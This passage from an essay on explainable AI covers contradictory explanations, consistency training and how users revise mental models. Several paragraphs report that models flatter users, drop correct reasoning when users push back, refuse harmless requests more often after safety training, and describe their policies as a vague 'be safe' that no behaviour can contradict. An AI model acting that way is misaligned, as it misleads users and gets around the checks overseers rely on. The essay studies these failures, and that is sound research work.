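Two explanations can be enough to reveal a contradiction. In the journal version of their paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) describe a club that admits people in disguise if they are under 60 and refuses them if they are older. The bouncer tells a 62-year-old that the club does not let in disguised people, and tells a 49-year-old that it does. Neither explanation is remarkable on its own, so the guests would have to compare them to notice the contradiction.

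Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. If *l* stands for a person's permitted features, *d* and *d*′ for two sets of forbidden features, and *C* for the model, then the pair is incoherent when

*C*(*l*, *d*) ≠ *C*(*l*, *d*′).

They prove that a model has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses forbidden features. If changing those features never changed a decision, the model would not be using them. The company cannot fix this with better wording, because the decisions themselves conflict.

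Finding such a pair can be hard. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from the records of German bank customers, and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status combined. They then swapped these features between real customers. Swapping all four changed the decision 4.25% of the time, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They estimate that to be 99% sure of not missing the discrimination, a user would have to test 160 pairs when swapping all four features and 2,555 when swapping only sex and marital status. (A direct calculation from their rates gives about 107 and 1,700.) Few rejected applicants would try that many, and the company could block anyone who did. Failing to find a pair also doesn't prove that the company is honest.

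Blatant discrimination is much easier to catch, because if a club admits all men and no women, any man and woman whose other features match form an incoherent pair.

This result is a serious objection to Jacovi and colleagues' position. An auditor catches a dishonest company by noticing that its decisions do not fit its explanations. Users who respond to every such conflict by assuming their own mental models are wrong ignore that evidence. For instance, the 62-year-old might decide that his disguise must have been worse than the younger guest's. His mental model would then be coherent, but he would miss the club's dishonesty.

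The objection applies to some contradictions more than others. The lender's two applicants differ in income, and perhaps in loans, so they are not an incoherent pair, and the conflict between their explanations does not show that the lender is hiding anything. Even a true incoherent pair shows only that the decision depended on something the explanation left out. Le Merrer and Trédan can treat such a pair as proof of deception because they assume explanations are complete and the model does not change. In practice, an honest but incomplete explanation, random variation or an update to the model could also produce an incoherent pair.

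### Concluding that the explanations are unreliable

A defender of Jacovi and colleagues can reply that blaming oneself is only one way to revise. A mental model can also include the belief that the explanations are false. The 62-year-old could conclude that the club refuses older people and lies about it. This conclusion removes the contradiction, correctly predicts the bouncer's next decisions and discards no evidence.

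The reply is good, within limits, and it fits the Duhem-Quine problem, which leaves users free to stop trusting an explanation instead of giving up their beliefs about the system. But it has two drawbacks.

First, it makes it hard to deny that the contradiction was a failure. According to the first premise, explanations are meant to help users predict new cases, and the 62-year-old predicts the bouncer best by ignoring what he says. Jacovi and colleagues count the whole process of revision as explanation, so they would have to call this a success. It would be more natural to say that the guest came to understand the club even though its explanation failed.

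Second, a user who believes that "the explanations are unreliable" can dismiss any conflict involving an explanation without learning anything about the system. The belief is useful only when it is specific. For example, "the bouncer leaves out age" implies that two guests who differ only in age will sometimes get different decisions, which the guests can test by going to the door together.

The reply therefore defends the advice to revise, but not the claim that a contradiction is no failure. It also means that what users should doubt first depends on the case. When an explanation leaves a lot unsaid, the user's own guess is the most likely mistake and usually the easiest to check. If the explanation states a full rule, or if two cases differ only in a feature that supposedly doesn't matter, it makes more sense to doubt the explanation first.

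Users on their own will seldom find an incoherent pair, because they rarely see decisions about people whose permitted features match theirs. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, and mention researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing using 43 accounts. Pooling works only if users report the contradictions they find, including those they have explained away.

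## Making the system's explanations agree with one another

A user who revises a mental model after every contradiction does work that the system's provider could have done. A rival view is that the provider should prevent the contradictions, or at least explain them.

### Explaining as a commitment to future conduct

Myers and Chater (2024), in *Interactive explainability*, argue that AI systems need only be as explainable as people are. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Nobody can follow its computations, yet people can explain themselves to one another. Myers and Chater therefore think it is a mistake to demand neural networks whose inner workings humans can understand. They would instead require a system to justify and defend its statements and actions coherently to a human questioner, and they want regulators to make this a key criterion.

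In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater and Myers point out that people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards, without meaning to mislead anyone. Listeners test these reasons by asking what the speaker would do if circumstances changed, and they object when today's answer conflicts with yesterday's. Giving a reason is therefore partly a promise about future choices. In Dix and colleagues' account of the argument, the man who prefers sausages to poultry has an implicit contract with his friends, and their trust depends on his later choices.

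Like Myers and Chater, Jacovi and colleagues compare AI explanations with human ones, do without a guarantee of faithfulness and rely on tests across cases. The two groups differ on who has to act when a test fails. If the man orders chicken the next evening, Jacovi and colleagues would have his friends revise their beliefs about his tastes, whereas Myers and Chater would expect him to account for the change. Myers and Chater's standard is better for a rejected applicant preparing an appeal.

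Holding a machine to such a contract is harder. A system that explains each case separately has no record of its earlier explanations unless its developers add one. Language models also defer too easily to users. Dix and colleagues cite research in which models abandoned correct reasoning once a user disagreed, so a user who objects that today's answer contradicts yesterday's may get an apology instead of a defence of the answer. Chater and Myers concede that a system could pass all their checks and still be unreliable, or even deceptive.

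*Cheat Mastermind and Explainable AI* (Dix, 2024) illustrates the demand for consistency with a variant of Mastermind, a game in which one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other works it out from clues. In the variant, the hider may change the pegs during the game as long as the new ones fit every clue so far. The clues never conflict, and the guesser eventually reaches the only row that fits them, even though the row could still change when the hider gave the early clues. A system could explain itself the same way, giving any reason that fits its past decisions and explanations, then keeping its later decisions consistent with that reason. Users would get better at predicting the system, although none of the reasons was true when the system gave it.

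### Four strategies

Dix and colleagues describe four ways in which a system could handle a conflict with its past explanations.

The system could simply highlight the conflict by storing its explanations, checking each new decision against them and telling the user when something appears not to fit. The loan officer would then hear about conflicts she might have missed. FRANK, a program that learns from people as they label data, already checks those people in a similar way, by comparing their new labels with rules based on earlier decisions.

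The system could also explain the conflict. Dix and colleagues suggest searching the training data for an example that lies between the two cases and does not fit the old explanation. The lender might find a past customer who earned $2,600, had no loans and repaid on time, which would suggest where the income explanation stops working. However, finding such a customer does not prove that this record caused the difference between the two decisions, and it could easily make an arbitrary decision look justified.

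The third strategy is to constrain the model. Developers invent training examples close to the explained case, label them as the old explanation implies and retrain the system on them. To keep the system consistent with the explanation "income below $3,000", the lender would add invented applicants who earn slightly less and label them all as rejections. Dix and colleagues warn that this strategy may reach its limits and may work only with some kinds of machine learning. The system would also be learning from invented records, which contain no evidence about who repays a loan.

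The fourth strategy bypasses the model wherever an old explanation applies.

### Past explanations as local rules

The algorithm for the fourth strategy keeps a list of pairs (*L*, *R*), where *L* is a region of inputs around a case that the system has explained and *R* is the explanation in the form of a rule. For each new case, the algorithm does the following:

1. Look for a stored pair whose region contains the case.
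2. If there is one, apply its rule, and give the rule as the explanation.
3. If there is none, get a decision and an explanation from the original model. Then choose a region around the case, turn the explanation into a rule and store the pair.

Suppose the lender starts with an empty list, and each region covers incomes within $400 of the explained applicant's income.

| Applicant | Regions that contain the case | Original model | Result |
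|---|---|---|---|
| $2,800, six years in job | None | Reject | Reject: income is below $3,000 |
| $2,500, steady job | First ($2,400 to $3,200) | Approve | Reject: income is below $3,000 |
| $3,500, three months in job | None | Reject | Reject: less than a year in job |
| $3,180, two months in job | First, and second ($3,100 to $3,900) | – | First rule approves, second rejects |

The second applicant is now refused a loan for the same reason as the first, so the contradiction that puzzled the loan officer never arises. But the original model would have approved the second applicant's loan.

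The fourth applicant falls where the two regions overlap. The first rule approves her because her income is above $3,000, but the second rejects her because she has just changed jobs. Dix and colleagues note that such overlaps need a further rule or an adjustment to the regions, but they do not choose one. If the oldest rule took precedence, she would get the loan, but only because the first applicant applied before the third. If the rule from the nearest case took precedence, she would be rejected, because her income is closer to the third applicant's ($320 away) than to the first's ($380 away). Either choice breaks one of the lender's two commitments. Cutting the first region off at $3,100 would remove the overlap, but would change the scope of an explanation people had begun to rely on.

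Overlaps can cause trouble even when the rules reach the same decision. Both rules would approve someone who earned $3,180 and had spent six years in the same job, one because of the income and the other because of the time in the job. Dix and colleagues would adjust the regions here too, although the system could report both reasons instead.

Once this strategy puts a rule in force, the explanation is perfectly faithful for every later case in the rule's region, because the rule makes the decision. But the explanation of the first case may have been wrong. If the first applicant's loans were the real reason for the rejection, a mistaken explanation has become lending policy. A related method, GLocalX, builds rules for all possible inputs before any new case arrives, which would at least let the lender inspect the policy first.

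### Supplying missing facts

Some contradictions arise because a language model recalls a fact in one case and not in another. Given the statement that a man was riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert, the model WT5 accepted that "a man is on a motorbike", with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. But it rejected "the man is riding a motorbike", with the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

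Jang and colleagues, whose search found this pair, tried to prevent such lapses by adding background knowledge to the input. Their method looks up each thing the input mentions in the ConceptNet database and adds the highest-scoring fact about it. For the dirt bike, it added that a dirt bike is a motorcycle and, less usefully, that air has oxygen. WT5 then accepted both statements and gave the same explanation for each.

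Across the models tested, the added facts prevented contradictions in 58% of the cases where the search had found one. About 20% of the cases that were inconsistent afterwards were new, so the added facts also caused some contradictions. The benefit varied widely between models. For WT5 on the premise-and-hypothesis task, the share of test cases where the search found a contradiction fell only from 12.88% to 11.45%.

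When this method works, it corrects the faulty answer as well as making the explanations consistent. It suits contradictions about public facts, but no general database could specify how much weight the lender's system should give steady employment.

### Training language models to be consistent

Developers can also train a model on examples of consistent explanations. Chen, Singh and colleagues did this with Llama 2 in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024), using two other language models to produce the examples. The first took a question and its explanation and wrote related questions. The second answered those questions in keeping with the original explanation. The researchers measured consistency as the share of Llama 2's answers to related questions that matched what a reader of the explanation would expect. This share rose from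 66.7% to 73.3% on the four sets of questions used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

The method could teach a model to repeat its mistakes consistently. If the model's original explanation is that all birds can fly, the consistent answer about penguins is that they can fly too. Llama 2's accuracy also rose by two to three percentage points on average, so this did not happen overall. But when Llama 2 generated its own training examples for one set of questions, its consistency improved by 4.4% while its accuracy fell by 5.4%.

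Consistency can improve because either the explanations or the answers change. Before the training, Llama 2 explained an answer about the television series *The Flash* by claiming that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. None of its answers to related questions fit this claim, and the training led it to give a more precise explanation. In another case, the model kept its explanation, which gave the release dates of two Marvel films, but changed its answers to related questions, raising consistency from 6% to 95%.

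Hase and Potts (2026) separate the two effects in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They reward a model for writing reasoning that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. The second model also makes predictions without seeing the reasoning. If those predictions improve too, the answers themselves have become more predictable.

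With planted hints, the improvement came from the reasoning. On one dataset, the second model detected 87% of influential hints, up from 12%. With ordinary altered questions, the small gains on two of the four datasets came from changes in the answers. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, and it barely helped with hints that pointed away from an answer.

In one of their examples, a woman ate the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and asked whether this was unacceptable, adding that she thought it was not. The untrained model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion. The trained model wrote that it would normally consider the act unacceptable but would adjust its answer to match her view. It still flattered her, but readers could now predict this from its reasoning.

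*Self-CTRL* lets developers choose between explanation training, which adjusts a model's description of itself to fit its behaviour, and behaviour training, which does the reverse. In one test, Llama 3.1 described how it handled various kinds of sensitive request, and another model wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to those descriptions. Explanation training raised the share that Llama did refuse from 36% to 92%. Behaviour training was better at making the model safe, cutting the success rate of harmful requests in a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%, and the model's descriptions of itself still misled a predictor of its behaviour more than they helped.

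Rewarding consistency alone is risky, because a model that claims to refuse everything and does so is perfectly consistent. *Self-CTRL* reports that models often drifted towards describing every policy as "be safe", a rule too vague for their behaviour to clearly contradict. To prevent this, the researchers penalised needless refusals and had a panel of AI judges with different ethical outlooks score the descriptions, since such judges tend to disagree about a vague rule. They warn that the training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

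A narrower kind of training may be more dependable. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular change to a prompt would alter their behaviour. The skill carried over to planted hints, which the training had not included. Training the models to write full explanations gave weaker and more mixed results.

Consistency training could also remove a useful warning, since inconsistent explanations can signal a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that this link was weak in Llama 2, with a correlation of 0.10. The correlation rose to 0.19 after the training, so inconsistency became a slightly better warning in this experiment. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the training removed only a small part of the inconsistency.

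### Stating limits and pairing explanations

If a contradiction arises because the user wrongly filled a gap in an explanation, the provider can fill that gap without changing the system, most simply with a disclaimer. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, give the example of a diabetes prediction with a note that the explanation applies only to this patient and that glucose may not be the most important factor for others. They doubt that disclaimers are enough, because an explanation leaves out too much for anyone to list, and warning users against one conclusion does not tell them the right one.

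One proposal is to add a second explanation that corrects the most likely misreading of the first. Suppose feature scores show that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual explanation could show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual could also mislead the patient into thinking that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the feature scores correct this.

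Xuan and colleagues measure what a second explanation *Y* adds to a first explanation *X* as

gain = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of intelligible information in *Y* and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount it shares with *X*. A rule and a counterfactual overlap too much to make a good pair. A counterfactual and a ranking of features for the whole system overlap too little, and users may struggle to connect them. The formula is a rough guide, since the suggested measures of information include an explanation's length and the number of new concepts in it. Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested their pairs on users.

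If the lender had told the loan officer that the system would have approved the first applicant without the two loans, she would have had little reason to assume a fixed cut-off, and the next approval would have surprised her much less.

### Choosing a remedy

Highlighting conflicts is the safest default. It takes little effort, does not change the system's decisions and hides nothing, though users would soon learn to ignore the flags if the system flagged every trivial difference. Explaining the conflict is more useful, provided the provider has tested the explanation by changing the feature it cites and checking that the decision changes.

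Local rules suit decisions where people need to know in advance how the system will treat them and where someone has approved the rules, such as eligibility for a fee waiver. They are a poor fit for medical diagnosis, because a patient is better off with a correct diagnosis that contradicts last week's explanation than with a wrong one that agrees with it. Developers face the same choice in training when a system's behaviour doesn't match its description. They should change the description if it is wrong and the behaviour is acceptable, but change the behaviour if the description is a policy that people have approved, such as a rule about dangerous requests.

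Le Merrer and Trédan's nightclub example shows why this choice matters. The club refuses guests in disguise only if they are 60 or older, and the bouncer never mentions age. The club could remove the contradiction by turning away everyone in disguise, which would end the discrimination but also exclude younger guests in disguise. Or the bouncer could start telling everyone he refuses that they are "not right for tonight". His explanations would no longer conflict, but the 62-year-old would lose his best evidence against the club.

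## How people change their beliefs when evidence conflicts

No provider can prevent every contradiction, so users will have to revise their mental models. Jacovi and colleagues' position depends on people doing this well. Logicians have a theory of how a rational person should revise beliefs, but psychologists have found that people do it rather differently.

### Giving up as little as possible

Researchers call the dominant theory of belief revision AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that includes everything that follows from them. To accept a new sentence *p* that conflicts with *K*, the person first stops believing the opposite of *p* and then adds *p*:

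*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

Here \* means revision, ÷ means removing a belief, + means adding one and ¬ means "not". In the first step, the person should give up as few beliefs as possible.

Because of the Duhem-Quine problem, logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors proposed keeping the beliefs that explain the most, which generally means giving up single facts before general laws. If the loan officer applied this advice mechanically when the second applicant was approved, she would doubt that the applicant earns $2,500 before she doubted her own rule, even though she guessed the rule from one case.

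"As few as possible" is also hard to define. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, proves that if two different revisions accept the same conflicting information, neither one's set of changes contains the other's. A person who keeps more old beliefs can also draw more new conclusions by combining them with the new information, and those conclusions are changes too. Rott argues that the formal theories do not really follow the principle of minimal change, although their supporters often present it as the main idea.

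### Explaining the conflict first

Suppose someone reads that a pilot who falls from a plane dies, and then that a particular pilot fell from a plane and survived. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, people prefer to look for a cause rather than make the smallest revision, which would be to accept that the rule failed once. They suggest that the plane was on the ground, or that the pilot landed in a deep snowdrift. The snowdrift explanation adds a belief, but a useful one, because it implies that other pilots might survive a fall into snow.

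*Changing your mind*, by Walsh and Johnson-Laird, reports four experiments that support this view. When participants explained an inconsistency, they tended to revise the general rule and keep the specific fact, which is the opposite of Gärdenfors's advice.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, ran three further studies online. In the first, 62 people each explained nine everyday puzzles. One puzzle was that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, but Alice was worried and did not. Participants could doubt that she was worried or qualify the rule, for example by suggesting that some people cope well with worry. Across all the puzzles, 83% of the explanations the researchers could classify changed a rule and 17% changed a fact.

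In the second study, 60 people received the same puzzles with an explanation supplied, and chose which statements to keep, alter or discard. About 86% of their revisions were of the larger kind, which usually meant changing a rule. The third study, with another 60 people, replaced each general rule with several specific ones so that the researchers could count the changes. Participants changed more statements than they needed to in 67% of cases. They made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest puzzles, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the most complex, where two were enough.

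The first two results are weaker than they look. Vasileiou and colleagues counted every change to a rule as more than minimal because they considered a rule to contain more information than a fact. They acknowledge that a standard version of the classical theory would accept changing either one. Adding an exception to a rule is also a fairly modest revision. In the second study, every explanation the researchers gave was an exception to a rule, and they told participants that it came from a trustworthy source.

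The third study is better evidence, but the average number of changes does not distinguish careful readers from careless ones, because some of the extra changes were sensible. In one puzzle, the Browns and the Smiths complain about loud rock music and loud electronic music. The Browns then fail to complain about the rock music, and the explanation is that neighbours on holiday do not complain. Changing one statement would restore consistency, but a careful reader would change two, because if the Browns are away they will not complain about electronic music either. Someone who also stopped expecting complaints from the Smiths would be going too far, since nothing suggests that they are away.

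### One exception or a new rule

In Paulino-Passos and Toni's example with two features, a user has read "if *f* > 0, the output is 1", but the system outputs 0 for (20, 5). A user who wants to change as little as possible could treat (20, 5) as a single exception and still predict 1 for every other case where *f* > 0. Another user might decide that the high value of *g* caused the change and adopt a general rule, predicting 0 whenever *g* is above 3.

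Suppose that the system outputs 0 when *f* > 10 and *g* > 3, and outputs 1 for every other input with *f* above 0. The two users would then make these predictions:

| Input (*f*, *g*) | System | Single exception | General rule about *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 8) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| (12, 4) | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| (20, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 8) | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

The users disagree about every input with *g* above 3 except (20, 5). Among these inputs, the user with the general rule is right when *f* is above 10, and the user with the single exception is right when *f* is 10 or below. Which user predicts better depends on the cases they meet. If *f* varies evenly between 0 and 40 and *g* between 0 and 10, the user with the exception will be wrong 52.5% of the time and the user with the general rule 17.5% of the time. If *f* varies only between 0 and 12.5, their error rates are 14%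 and 56%, respectively.

The general rule is too broad because it omits the condition on *f*. A user who read the system's second explanation in full and kept both conditions would predict every case correctly. But many explanations give only one reason, as the lender's did, and leave the user to guess the rest. The first two inputs, (5, 0) and (20, 5), differ in both features, so the rule that any *f* above 10 leads to an output of 0 fits them just as well, though it would fail for (20, 2).

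People's preference for explanations is favorable to Jacovi and colleagues' account, since users would learn nothing about other cases from a single exception. But this preference also means that users will sometimes replace one overly general rule with another.

### Dismissing the evidence

People may also keep their beliefs unchanged. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) drew on the history of science and studies of students to identify seven ways people respond to data that conflict with a theory. The table applies these responses to the loan officer after the system approves the applicant who earns $2,500.

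| Response | What the officer might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Carry on without thinking about the approval |
| Reject the data | Assume that someone typed the wrong income |
| Exclude the data | Decide that her rule was never about this type of loan |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Keep her rule and expect the puzzle to be solved later |
| Reinterpret the data | Suppose that a bonus took the applicant's real income above $3,000 |
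| Make a peripheral change | Add an exception for people with steady jobs |
| Change the theory | Conclude that there is no fixed income cut-off |

Only the last two responses change her mental model. If she ignores, rejects or excludes the approval, she in effect removes it from the cases her model has to fit. The model will then seem coherent to her, although it is no more accurate than before.

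In one of Chinn and Brewer's examples, children of six or seven believed that every block balances at its middle. When blocks with lead hidden at one end kept falling off, the children declared them impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. Adults respond similarly. In a study of undergraduates whose correct laboratory results contradicted their beliefs, 45% blamed an error in the experiment, and almost half of those could not say specifically what had gone wrong. Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested their list of seven responses to conflicting evidence in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported the list but led them to add an eighth response.

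Dismissing surprising evidence is often reasonable. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that a scientist who dismissed every claim of a great new discovery would be right 95% of the time. An AI system's outputs and explanations can also vary by chance, so a user has some reason to doubt a single odd result.

When people know that evidence is unreliable, they may doubt only the results they dislike. In experiments by Michael Gorman, participants tried to discover a rule and learned that results contradicting their guesses had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often rejected these results, apparently assuming they were errors. A user who knows that an explanation method is unreliable could dismiss unwelcome explanations for the same reason. Repeating the case is a simple remedy if the errors are independent, because at a 20% error rate, two results in a row would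 both be wrong only 4% of the time.

People change their minds under the right conditions. Chinn and Brewer describe a study of 12 people who thought that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces. After seeing evidence against this theory, only three switched to the correct one, that volume determines it. But a lesson designed around such evidence persuaded more than 70% of adolescents in a single session.

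*Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies in which people found an inconsistency harder to detect after they had explained it. A loan officer who has thought of a good reason for the approval may therefore forget that there was anything to report to the lender.

People also tend to find detailed explanations too convincing. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that participants rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. The combination cannot be more probable, because the cause is present whenever both are. This is a particular problem with language models, whose false explanations can be as detailed as their true ones.

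### First impressions

The order in which users see cases can affect their mental models. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which students used a system that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the system recognised reliably, and four involved things it often got wrong. Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 started with the system's strengths and 53 with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each result.

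Students who started with the strengths made more mistakes about the rules, probably because they trusted the system too much. Those who started with the weaknesses made fewer mistakes, but underestimated the system's performance on the things it was good at recognising, even though they saw these later. Both effects were modest, and the order accounted for about 6% of the variation between students.

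The explanations did not help students predict the system's results. In a simulation test, students who had seen explanations were correct 59.9% of the time and the others 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker effects of order in two larger experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box supposedly marking where an AI model had found a face, and had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, the model was correct on 60% of the photographs overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% during the session for some participants and fell by the same amount for others. When the model misplaced the box on a difficult photograph, participants'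 final boxes overlapped with the model's by 19% on average if they saw most of its errors early, and by 24% if they saw most of them late. The two groups gave the model almost the same ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions and believed that the model had been updated between them. Its performance in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed. If so, providers have another reason to announce updates.

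These results are reassuring about people's willingness to correct a model, but less so about their mental models of it, because participants could judge each box from the photograph without predicting where the model would put the next one. Nourani and colleagues' students, by contrast, had to work out what their system could recognise.

### Looking for agreement

Users who choose their own cases may choose ones likely to confirm what they already believe. Someone who thinks the output is 0 whenever *g* is above 3 might try (20, 8), (25, 9) and (30, 5), and would be right each time. All three have a high *f*, like the case that suggested the rule. Trying (5, 8), which has a low *f*, would reveal the mistake.

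People can also interpret the same evidence differently depending on what they believe. In another of Chinn and Brewer's examples, a ninth-grade girl thought that mustard causes colds but chocolate bars do not. She saw the same pattern of evidence for both, with no link to colds. She correctly concluded that chocolate bars made no difference, but for mustard she cited only the cases where someone had caught a cold.

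Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that seeing LIME explanations of an AI system's predictions changed people's beliefs about which information mattered for the task. The beliefs changed unevenly, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias.

More recent evidence suggests that people do respond to contradictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) analysed 60,252 changes of belief after AI recommendations. People with extreme beliefs hardly changed them when the recommendation agreed, but changed them more when it disagreed. However, both this study and Bauer and colleagues' measured beliefs about the task, not the AI system. A loan officer could learn from a recommendation that an applicant is a good risk without learning anything about how the system judges applicants.

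The same contradiction may also affect two users differently. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* distinguishes people who reason by looking for counterexamples from people who weigh all the evidence statistically. In one study, the first group was more likely to revise a judgement after a single piece of contrary evidence. Revising this readily helps with a system that follows strict rules but is a disadvantage with one whose outputs vary by chance.

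Looking for confirmation can help, since a user who abandoned every idea at the first contradiction would never find out where each one works. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn mention an argument that the physicist Michael Faraday benefited from trying to confirm his ideas early and disprove them late. The user with the rule about *g* could do the same by first trying a few inputs like (20, 8) and then inputs with a low *f*.

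## How an iterative explanation session could run

Jacovi and colleagues think explanation should ideally be interactive, with each step depending on the user's current mental model and the contradictions found so far. They describe this process in a few sentences and don't specify who should do what. A session that people could run needs more detail, and it also needs written records, because users easily forget a contradiction once they have thought of a reason for it.

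### One round of a session

Each round could have seven steps. In the table, "rule" means the user's mental model as she has written it down.

| Step | User | System | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain | Picks a case | Gives the output, an explanation and its scope | All of these, and the version of the model |
| 2. Predict | States the output she expects in another case | Withholds the output | The prediction, or "can't tell" |
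| 3. Show | Reads the result | Gives the output and a new explanation | Both |
| 4. Compare | Checks the output against her prediction, and the new explanation against earlier cases | Flags possible conflicts | Any contradiction |
| 5. Revise | Rules out chance and updates, then changes her rule | Applies the new rule to all the stored cases | The old rule and the new one |
| 6. Choose | Picks a case that could prove the new rule wrong | Suggests cases | Why she picked it |
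| 7. Stop or repeat | Decides whether she has tested enough | Counts the tests she has passed | The number of tests, and who chose the cases |

The user has to commit to a prediction before she sees the output. If she sees the output first, she can easily persuade herself that she expected it, and the contradiction goes unnoticed.

The loan officer reads that income was the main reason for the first rejection and writes down "reject if income is below $3,000". She predicts that the system will reject the applicant who earns $2,500, but it approves him. She resubmits both applications, gets the same results, and changes her rule to "reject if income is below $3,000 and the applicant has existing loans". The software confirms that the new rule fits both stored cases, since the second applicant has no loans. She should next try a case that could prove this rule wrong, such as an applicant who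 earns $5,000 and has two loans. The new rule implies an approval, but if loans alone are enough for a rejection, the system will reject the application.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a similar structure proposed by the argumentation scholar Douglas Walton, in which an explanation dialogue is followed by an examination dialogue that tests whether the explanation succeeded. Most explanation software offers only the explanation dialogue. Three existing designs each cover part of the full session, and they differ mainly in how much work they leave to the user.

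### Model reconciliation

In model reconciliation, the system does nearly everything. The idea comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose plan is the best available but looks foolish to someone with different beliefs about what the robot can do. The robot explains the plan by correcting some of those beliefs.

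Let π be the robot's plan and *M*_H the user's model of the task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The corrections turn *M*_H into a new model *M*′. The explanation is complete if

*C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′),

where *C*(π, *M*′) is what the plan costs according to the corrected model and *C*\*(*M*′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. In other words, the user should no longer be able to think of a better plan. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, and the system looks for the smallest set of corrections that meets the condition. It starts from the user's model and changes one item at a time until the plan comes out cheapest.

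The example in the paper is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block to another location. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its "tuck" action does both. The user knows none of this:

| | Robot's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires | Arm tucked, torso lowered | Nothing special |
| Tucking results in | Arm tucked, torso lowered | Arm tucked |
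| Cheapest plan | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Pick up, move, put down |

The user thinks that tucking the arm is a wasted step. The single correction that the robot can move only with its arm tucked is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in the user's model too.

The same method could work for loan decisions if the test were whether the rule implies the decision, rather than whether the plan is optimal. If the system assumes the officer believes the rule "reject applicants below $3,000", the smallest correction that accounts for the second applicant's approval might be to add "only if they have existing loans".

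An explanation may need to correct only a few of the errors in a user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues created faulty user models by randomly deleting parts of the correct ones. In two of their three test settings, the user's model differed from the robot's in ten places, but one to three corrections were enough to justify the plan. In the third, the explanations had to include nearly all of the five differences. On one problem, the search for the necessary corrections took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

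A minimal explanation leaves the user's other mistakes uncorrected, so it can stop working when the user learns more. Suppose Fetch's user discovers that moving also requires a lowered torso. The user still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so the robot's plan now seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type of explanation, called monotonic, that no later correction can undo. For Fetch, it consists of two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it. A monotonic explanation is never shorter than the minimal one and usually takes much longer to compute. It is the better choice for a user who will work with the system for months, but it guarantees only that the explained plan will keep making sense, and the user may still mispredict the next plan.

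In a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people. They used an imaginary rescue mission in which a robot was inside a damaged building and a commander was outside with an outdated map that did not show where rubble blocked the way.

In the first study, participants played the robot and corrected the commander's map to justify a route. Of the 22 participants, 12 could include as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal explanations. People can evidently give minimal explanations, but they don't seem to unless asked to be brief. Many participants also added written comments, which suggests they didn't think map corrections were enough.

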